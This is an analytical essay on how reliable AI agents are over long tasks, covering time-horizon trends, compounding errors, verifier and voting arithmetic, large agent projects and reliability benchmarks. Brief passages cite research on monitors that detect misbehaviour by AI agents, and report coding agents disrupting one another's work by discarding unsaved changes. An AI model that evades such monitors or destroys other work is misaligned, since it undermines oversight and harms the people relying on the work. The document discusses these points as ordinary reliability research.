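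Solutions to open problems in mathematics are evidence that doesn't depend on a benchmark, since nobody could have trained a model on the answers. In early December 2026 the LessWrong writer djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

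djbinder found no evidence that AI had merely searched for counterexamples, which can be easier than building a theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The count is very hard to reconcile with the view that models had reached their limit in 2025. But it measures capability and almost nothing about reliability, since a model needs to get a proof right only once. Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a related point in *General capability*: for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero can be transformative, and a higher one is only a bonus. Bookkeeping, by contrast, has to be right consistently. The rate at which problems are solved may also fall even if models keep improving, because people built up the list over decades and the problems still open are probably harder on average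 than the 32 that were solved.

### Whether the trend rules out a plateau

If progress in software had stopped with GPT-5, as the announcements of a wall in August 2025 suggested, later models' horizons would have stayed near three hours. Six months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its wide confidence interval was 5 hours. The doubling then continued until at least November 2026. So although the exact horizons are uncertain, models had not plateaued in checkable software work by that date.

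The next few years are harder to predict, because METR's trend has no known mechanism. METR fits a curve to each model separately and then plots the results against release dates, which doesn't explain why the points should lie on a straight line or what would bend it. The companies have been increasing compute, spending and staff all along, and the line may simply reflect those increases. If so, the trend will last as long as the increases continue.

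OpenAI's data show that a single smooth trend line can be misleading. The company has published the pretraining loss of its main models, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. People who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled therefore seem to have been right about OpenAI's released models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Yet over those years METR's horizon rose from minutes to hours, almost entirely through reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

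Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company took its measurements, and OpenAI admits that it used little test text. But if the graph is right, one source of progress levelled off for years while another took over, and the change was not visible in the horizons. Both sources could also stall together one day, and we could not tell from the horizons beforehand.

Lewis goes further and doubts that any existing chart can show whether AI is accelerating or hitting a wall. That would require a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but they can't measure how far apart they are. A tenfold rise in horizon might be an enormous advance in real ability or a modest one. This is a sound objection to claims that capability in general is growing exponentially. It is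 a weaker objection to the narrower observation that models keep completing tasks that earlier models couldn't, because that observation requires only a ranking.

Progress could also slow without stopping. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. A year at the recent pace would raise that to about 120 hours, or three working weeks. A year at the slower pace of 2019 to 2025 would still raise it to about 44 hours, a little over one working week.

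## Whether errors accumulate at a fixed rate in practice

The calculation of how errors multiply over a long chain of steps assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that nobody corrects mistakes. Researchers have been testing both assumptions since 2025. In their experiments, a model's accuracy often changes during a task, sometimes for the worse, and correcting mistakes can help a great deal when there is a good way to check for them.

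### A running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so simple that a long run would test only whether a model can keep repeating the same steps correctly. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The task required no planning, and the prompt contained all the necessary information.

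They tested open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

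The model's accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Either the longer conversation made the task harder, or the model's earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the model was still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

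Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone was no longer a problem, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. This may be because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

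The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's habit of continuing a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn largely afresh.

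Other remedies were less useful. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks like a running total, where older turns no longer matter. When told to recheck their previous answer, the Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped.

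Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a constant error rate, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in every 10,000 additions. These figures are from 2025, and the four reasoning models are now several generations old.

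Keeping a running total is an artificial test, since any real agent would use a calculator. To see whether self-conditioning matters in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent tests. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it failed. These percentages depend on personal judgment, because it is often unclear which step in a run was wrong.

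Reasoning, which all the leading models now use, therefore seems to deal with one way that mistakes lead to more mistakes. It can't deal with the other, in which a mistake changes what the agent has to work with. If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 10, the file is still missing at step 50, even if the model reasons afresh at every step.

### Whether agents have a half-life

Outside such experiments, researchers rarely know what counts as a step. In 2025, Ord measured tasks by the minutes a person would need and proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent's half-life would then be its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

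The fixed-rate model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicted that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these lengths as 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

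People seemed to do better. Those in METR's study succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's figure of 6.25% is the value for six hours), but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and fixing their errors, or perhaps the group included some very good engineers who account for most of the successes on long tasks.

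Nine months later he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(success) = exp(−(t ÷ λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall scale, and k describes how the risk per minute changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

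The agent in the earlier example completes eight-hour tasks half the time. If k were 0.6, it would complete 16-hour tasks 35% of the time instead of 25%, but the longest task it could complete 99% of the time would shrink from about seven minutes to 25 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows these horizons, though much useful work requires 99% reliability or more.

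The apparent fall in risk may come only from the mixture of easy and hard tasks in METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* avoids this problem by using repeated runs. If the risk per minute is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so an agent should succeed at both short runs about as often as at the long one. If it succeeds at both short runs more often than that, this suggests that the risk rises as the task goes on.

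On METR's data, this test found no model whose risk clearly fell. In the older of two data sets, the risk seemed to rise for all five leading models. In the newer one, it rose for three of the five models that allowed the strictest comparison. But the rise disappeared for all ten leading models when the analysis kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimated the time needed. The test also can't distinguish a risk that rises during a task from long tasks being harder per minute throughout. Settling that would require running agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

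Assuming a constant failure rate is therefore still a fair rough guide to how an agent will do on tasks near its 50% horizon, but it is a poor basis for confident claims about 99% reliability, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

### Runs that go off the rails

When researchers deliberately lengthen the same kind of task, success often collapses suddenly. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a test called HORIZON, which extends tasks by inserting extra steps or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

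Under the simple formula, each added part lowers the overall success rate by less than the one before. If every part has a 90% chance of success, the overall rate goes from 90% to 81%, then 73%, then 66%. Wang and colleagues instead found that success held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply to a low level. The drop came after only a slight increase in length for web tasks, but later for operating-system and database tasks.

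They also had a language model sort the failures by cause, after checking its judgment against a person's on 40 runs. Bad planning and losing track of earlier instructions were both major causes. In one typical case, an agent told to buy only new goods set the right filter, navigated through many pages and then put a refurbished item in the cart.

The sharp drop is evidence against a constant risk per part, but it isn't decisive because the added parts differed in length and difficulty. Wang and colleagues also conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but their data can't establish this. The models they compared across all four settings, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, are both from 2025, and the time horizons METR measures have become much longer since then.

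Chen and colleagues, in their survey of research on long tasks, call independent errors "a useful null model", a baseline for measuring real agents. They think real outcomes are closer to all or nothing. Their best example is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's memory for text was. Another study in the survey found that coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, which wouldn't happen if every step carried the same independent risk.

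A business can manage occasional derailment more easily than steady decay, provided that someone can tell which runs have derailed. If one run in five derails at random, restarting the bad runs once raises the success rate from 80% to 96%. Restarting helps much less when the task itself causes the failure, which METR's repeated runs suggest is often the case.

Some failures go unnoticed. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false statements at the start of a chain of four agents that produced financial analyses. Each agent passed its work to the next, so a false figure was used in a calculation, then written into a report, and finally approved as part of a conclusion. GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last. Almost a quarter of the errors reached the final report undetected.

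Checking facts at every handover worked much better than checking only at the end. When the system checked only at the end, 58.4% of the false statements remained, just 2.3 percentage points less than with no checking. When it used the same tools at every handover, 16.2% remained. A wrong revenue figure is much easier to check against the source document than a paragraph about strong growth.

### The arithmetic of repair

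Miranda proposes replacing the simple formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose that an agent on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and an agent off track has a 20% chance of getting back. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If x is the share of time on track, then

0.01 × x = 0.20 × (1 − x)

so x is 0.20 ÷ 0.21, or about 95%. The agent is on track about 95% of the time after 100 steps, 1,000 steps or a million. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

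The chance of recovering from an error matters most here, and a test of single steps doesn't measure it. If that chance falls from 20% to 2%, the agent is on track only two thirds of the time.

The model overestimates the reliability of agents that can do lasting damage. Suppose that each step an agent takes while off track also carries a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The agent then has about a 63% chance of avoiding such a mistake over 1,000 steps, but only a 1% chance over 10,000. Its chance of success again decays exponentially, though about 20 times more slowly than before. Repair prevents this decay completely only if every mistake can be repaired.

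An agent doesn't need to detect its own mistakes if a verifier detects them. Suppose the agent gets each step wrong 1% of the time, a verifier checks every step before the next one begins, and the agent redoes any step the verifier rejects. Then only the errors the verifier misses can make the job fail.

| Share of errors the verifier catches | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
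| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Redoing steps adds very little work here, because only about one step in 100 needs it. Most of the extra work is checking all 1,000. The table also shows that a mediocre verifier is nearly useless for long jobs. With one that catches half of all errors, the job still fails more than 99% of the time.

Adding a second verifier helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If each catches 95% of errors independently of the other, only one error in 400 gets past both, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 60% to about 98%. If the second is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same errors, the chance stays at 60%, however many copies are added. This is a serious problem when a model checks its own work, because a model that misread the instructions while doing the job will probably misread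 them in the same way while checking it.

The research Chen and colleagues surveyed supports this. Models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they get outside feedback, such as a test result, on whether they were right. In work on detecting misbehaviour by AI agents, three different monitors outperformed three copies of one monitor by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of computing.

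Outside checks also miss errors. Chen and colleagues cite a study of software repairs that had passed their tests. Nearly 30% of the repaired programs behaved differently from versions repaired by a person. Some of those differences may be harmless, but a test suite can't catch a fault that nobody thought to test for.

### A million steps without a mistake

A striking demonstration of error repair used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution usually solved puzzles with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

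Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that doesn't reason before answering. They split the job into single moves and asked a fresh copy of the model for each move and the resulting position. Each copy saw only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, so no long record of earlier mistakes could mislead it.

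Several copies answered the same question, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. If each copy is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

If each copy of the model gets one step in 1,000 wrong, requiring a three-vote lead results in a wrong move about once in a billion steps, which is good enough for a million-step puzzle. A single copy with the same error rate would make about a thousand mistakes on that puzzle.

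This kind of reliability takes surprisingly little compute. At that error rate, a 95% chance of finishing without a mistake requires a lead of two votes for a thousand steps, three for a million and four for a billion. The number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total compute grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. This holds only when each copy does a very small part of the job. When a copy has to make many moves in one answer, two copies rarely produce the same correct sequence, and the compute needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of moves.

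Voting fails if the copies make the same mistakes, so Meyerson and colleagues also threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Such answers were often a sign that the model had become confused, and discarding them reduced the number of moves on which two copies were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds to settle, for no obvious reason. The run needed more than three million answers and finished without an error.

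The result shows that language models can carry out very long chains of steps, but not that they can do so in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the job into steps beforehand. Each step also had one correct answer, so a program could count votes by comparing text, and a few lines described the entire state of the puzzle. Few jobs meet these conditions. Two good versions of a paragraph in a legal brief won't match word for word, and a lawyer who could divide the brief into a thousand tiny questions with definite answers would have done most of the work already. Meyerson and colleagues recognise this limitation and call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question. Their early attempts at it, on multiplying large numbers, were promising.

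Their success with voting seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that a majority vote barely helped. The results probably differ because every voter in the running-total experiment read the same history, including its errors, and so tended to make the same mistakes. Fresh copies of a model with very little to read make more independent errors.

### Two long projects with strong checks

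In 2026, AI agents completed at least two very large projects that nobody had divided into tiny steps in advance. Both projects had unusually good ways to catch mistakes.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. If Claude had translated 99.9% of those lines correctly, more than 500 would still have been wrong. The job took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimates that it would have taken a small team of engineers a year.

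The first complete draft didn't work at all, which the simple formula would count as a final failure. But the agents had three kinds of check to work through. Rust, the new language, has a compiler that rejects many common memory errors. Bun also had a test suite of a million individual checks, written in a third language so the same tests could run on the old program and the new one. And two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that would have released the same memory twice, although the compiler had accepted it.

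Reviewers that run on the same model as the author may share its blind spots, but the compiler and the tests don't depend on any model's judgment. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days checking the agents' output. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions to prevent a repeat instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the main run, for example, agents began to disrupt one another's work with commands that hide or discard unsaved changes, so he banned those commands and restarted.

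Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026. Sumner says Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it uses the new version.

The other project was a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down under these equations, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found such a breakdown in 88 hours. It took another 17 hours to put the argument into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

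The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. Even if only one token in a billion introduced a fatal error, the chance of avoiding such an error throughout would be practically zero. This didn't matter, because the agents pursued many separate lines of argument, and nearly all of the text could be wrong as long as one line was right. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches.

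OpenAI's staff also steered the search. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. The staff later collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

Lean then checked every inference in the result. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the paper is 166 pages long and quotes a mathematical physicist who thought no person had yet checked all of it. Someone still has to confirm that Lean verified the intended statement, but that takes far less work than following the proof.

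OpenAI's researchers estimate that this way of working cost millions of dollars. Willison calculates that the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the share for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million. That is a low price for one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but few employers would pay that much for a report.

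Both projects also let the agents fail without affecting outsiders. Sumner could have abandoned the translation before he adopted it, and OpenAI lost only computing time on the groups that found nothing. But when an agent negotiates with suppliers or answers customers, other people act on its mistakes before a verifier can reject them.

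## Whether each further gain in reliability costs more

When nothing checks a model's work, its failure rate limits what people can leave it to do. Karpathy thinks each tenfold cut in failures takes the same amount of work, but in the harsher version of the march of nines, each cut takes more work than the last. In 2026 several groups published relevant figures, some from elementary questions asked repeatedly and others from real jobs inside AI companies.

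### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Google, tested how often the best models fail at things most people find easy. Most benchmarks test how hard a problem a model can solve. The team wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

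The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants of a question. All five were able to answer the questions, since they scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. The least consistent model scored nearly 99% by that lenient standard and 19% by the strict one.

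Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict score mostly shows how a 3% error rate feels to someone who uses the model all day.

The choice of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy ones. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. If all five models had a 5% chance of getting a question wrong on each try, it would still have qualified 64% of the time. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports that leading models made significant progress on the test within six months. Some of that progress is probably real, but the questions were picked for the older models' mistakes, so any newer model that makes different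 mistakes will look more reliable than it is.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer reduced these errors far less than it reduced errors on text. A company can therefore get somewhat more reliable results on text by paying for more reasoning, but for pictures it may have to wait for a better model.

### Repeating the same job

Agents can be unreliable in more ways than a model that answers a single question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with a reworded request, a renamed data field or a tool that stops responding. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success, and safety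 is how much harm its failures cause. Narayanan and Kapoor, two members of the Princeton group that wrote the paper, had described the capability-reliability gap in 2024.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

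Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but a combined reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues call this "an industry-wide plateau".

I'd be wrong to let that phrase stand unqualified, though, because the parts of the score moved differently.

Most agents already coped well with technical faults, which left little room for improvement, but many still did worse when their instructions were reworded. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. The combined score doesn't reflect that improvement because Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, so that an average can't hide a rare disaster.

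Predictability improved in calibration but not clearly in discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and recent models are noticeably better at this. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't, and some of the newest models did worse. This makes it harder to manage an imperfect system by checking only the doubtful cases.

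The measure of consistency needs careful reading. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. But an agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. If it improves from no successes to four out of five, it becomes far more useful, yet its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate consistency from accuracy, which is reasonable, but it means that a reliability score can stay flat while the number of failures falls steeply.

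Their low consistency scores also seem to conflict with METR's data, in which repeated attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since a simulated customer or a live website can respond differently each time. Other researchers had also found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and when the Princeton group dropped those tasks, nearly every agent's predictability and safety scores improved.

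### Real jobs at OpenAI

Companies care more about how well agents do the company's work than how well they do in airline simulations. In its November report, OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they succeeded 72% of the time at answering technical questions but only 29% of the time at building environments for training and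 testing models.

These are estimates, and they depend on OpenAI's methods. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Task lengths were also estimated. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed at least one human intervention. A classifier can also be too generous. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

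The mix of tasks changed as well. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. This could bias the success rate upward if researchers learn what agents are good at and hand over more suitable work, or downward if they come to trust the agents and hand over harder work.

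OpenAI's researchers find the agents well worth using, even with a success rate below 50%. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months. These researchers build the agents, so they are not typical customers. They are also unusually good at spotting bad output, which makes an unreliable agent more valuable to them than to most offices.

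### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the companies' figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He puts the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

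Naam adjusts his OpenAI figure in the agents' favour because some requests are too ambiguous for anyone to complete, some are impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools break. If 15% of requests are hopeless for reasons like these, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which is odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. In OpenAI's October data, success falls so gradually with task length that this stricter requirement would reduce the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time to about an eighth. Naam is therefore right to adjust, but the exact number of minutes depends heavily on how many requests he treats as hopeless.

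Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Dividing the benchmark lengths by ten still leaves them three to four times longer than those for real work. The messiness of real work could explain much of the rest. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and that their goals can change along the way.

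METR doesn't treat the time horizon as a universal measure. In January METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A 33-fold gap between two kinds of work is therefore unremarkable, but Naam's figures come from coding and research inside AI companies, which is close to what METR tests. That makes them a serious objection to using benchmark hours to forecast unsupervised work.

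OpenAI's published figures offer a rough check on Naam's claim about slow growth. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two success rates for March gives 50% success on tasks of about 50 minutes and 80% on tasks of about 13 minutes. For October, the lengths are about two and a quarter hours and 16 minutes. The 50% length more than doubled, while the 80% length rose by only about a quarter. This estimate is crude because it uses only two rounded figures for each month and extends the curve well below two hours. Still, it is consistent with Naam's view that agents' ability to do longer tasks improved much faster than their reliability on short ones.

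This pattern could arise if agents usually fail at a few kinds of task, since those failures would keep the average success rate below 80% even for short tasks. If so, a company can get better results by choosing which tasks to delegate. For example, OpenAI's agents already succeed close to 80% of the time at monitoring training runs.

The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's argument against a critic who infers very fast progress from exponential benchmark trends. On the other side, thezvi relies on METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. That finding doesn't contradict Naam, because it comes from benchmark scores, and capability can accelerate while dependable performance on everyday requests improves slowly.

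People also fail at many long tasks, as METR's testers did. Judging the agents fairly would require knowing how often people succeed at the same requests, with the same vague instructions and broken tools.

### Correct answers that are harder to check

Answers can become more accurate while their sourcing gets worse. In one test of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above many search results, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

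Multiplying the figures shows that the share of all answers that were both correct and supported fell from 54% to 40%. The summary is now wrong less often, which helps readers who simply believe it, but readers who click the links to check it are worse off because the links confirm fewer of the correct answers. In the earlier formula for labour saved, both p and c, the work of checking, went up.

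Google objected that the test didn't reflect what people search for. That is a fair criticism of the measured levels of accuracy and support, since ordinary searches may be easier or harder, but it doesn't explain why the two moved in opposite directions.

### Three scales for the same improvement

Whether reliability is improving quickly depends partly on the scale. Percentage points count how many more tasks out of a hundred succeed. Odds divide the chance of success by the chance of failure, so 80% is 4 to 1. Nines measure how far the failure rate has fallen. With fractions allowed, the number of nines is

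−log₁₀(1 − p)

| Improvement | Percentage points | Odds multiplied by | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two-to-four-hour tasks: 23% to 46% | 23 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI, four-to-eight-hour tasks: 13% to 35% | 22 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| AI Overviews: 85% to 91% | 6 | 1.8 | 0.22 |

OpenAI's agents improved almost four times as much as AI Overviews in percentage points, but less in nines. The agents' failure rate on OpenAI's shorter tasks fell by 30%, from 77% to 54%, while the failure rate of AI Overviews fell by 40%, from 15% to 9%.

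Percentage points are useful to a manager who checks everything, because each extra success saves someone from redoing a task. Nines matter more to someone who wants to stop checking. Odds are useful for tracking a model's ability over time, because steady improvement on the type of curve METR uses multiplies the odds by a constant factor.

The choice also changes the forecast. Suppose OpenAI's agents keep improving on two-to-four-hour tasks at their pace between March and October. If the odds of success keep multiplying by 2.9 every seven months, success reaches 90% after about 16 months and 99% after about 32. If the agents instead gain 0.15 of a nine every seven months, success reaches 90% after almost three years and 99% after about six and a half. Both forecasts extend the same two data points, which don't favour either.

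In the faster forecast, success goes from 46% to 71% in the first seven months, then to 87%, 95% and 98%. The percentage gains shrink, but the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, and each new nine arrives about 16 months after the previous one. A flattening percentage is therefore weak evidence that reliability becomes harder to improve in the last 20%.

### What another nine costs

Nobody has directly measured the cost of adding another nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) on ordinary work. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But much of that increase paid for more work rather than more dependable work, so it doesn't show the cost of greater reliability. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times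 as much as in May.

Ord's figures on longer reasoning, with an answer costing a dollar at 80% accuracy, allow a rough calculation for a single model. Each tenfold increase in cost multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. If that continued, 99% accuracy would cost about $200 an answer and 99.9% nearly $10,000, so each additional nine of reliability would cost around 50 times as much as the one before. This extrapolates far beyond Ord's data, but it suggests that longer reasoning alone is a very expensive way to reach high reliability.

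By contrast, the voting method from the Towers of Hanoi experiment adds reliability at a small extra cost. If each copy of the model gets one step in a thousand wrong, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote cuts errors another thousandfold, which adds three nines of reliability. Few jobs suit this method, though. The cost of each further nine can therefore stay nearly constant or rise steeply, depending on whether the work allows cheap, independent checks.

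New models can also make the same level of reliability cheaper. Ord's calculation assumes the model stays the same, but OpenAI's agents improved between March and October partly because OpenAI replaced the models behind them.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the last-20% claim. Models are getting better at succeeding dependably more slowly than at succeeding sometimes, and the remaining failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as reading pictures or writing inference code. The evidence doesn't establish that every further nine must be harder to gain than the last. The claim that a system with few nines is nearly worthless fits the data worst, because OpenAI's researchers would sacrifice a lot to keep agents that fail at more than half of their longer tasks.

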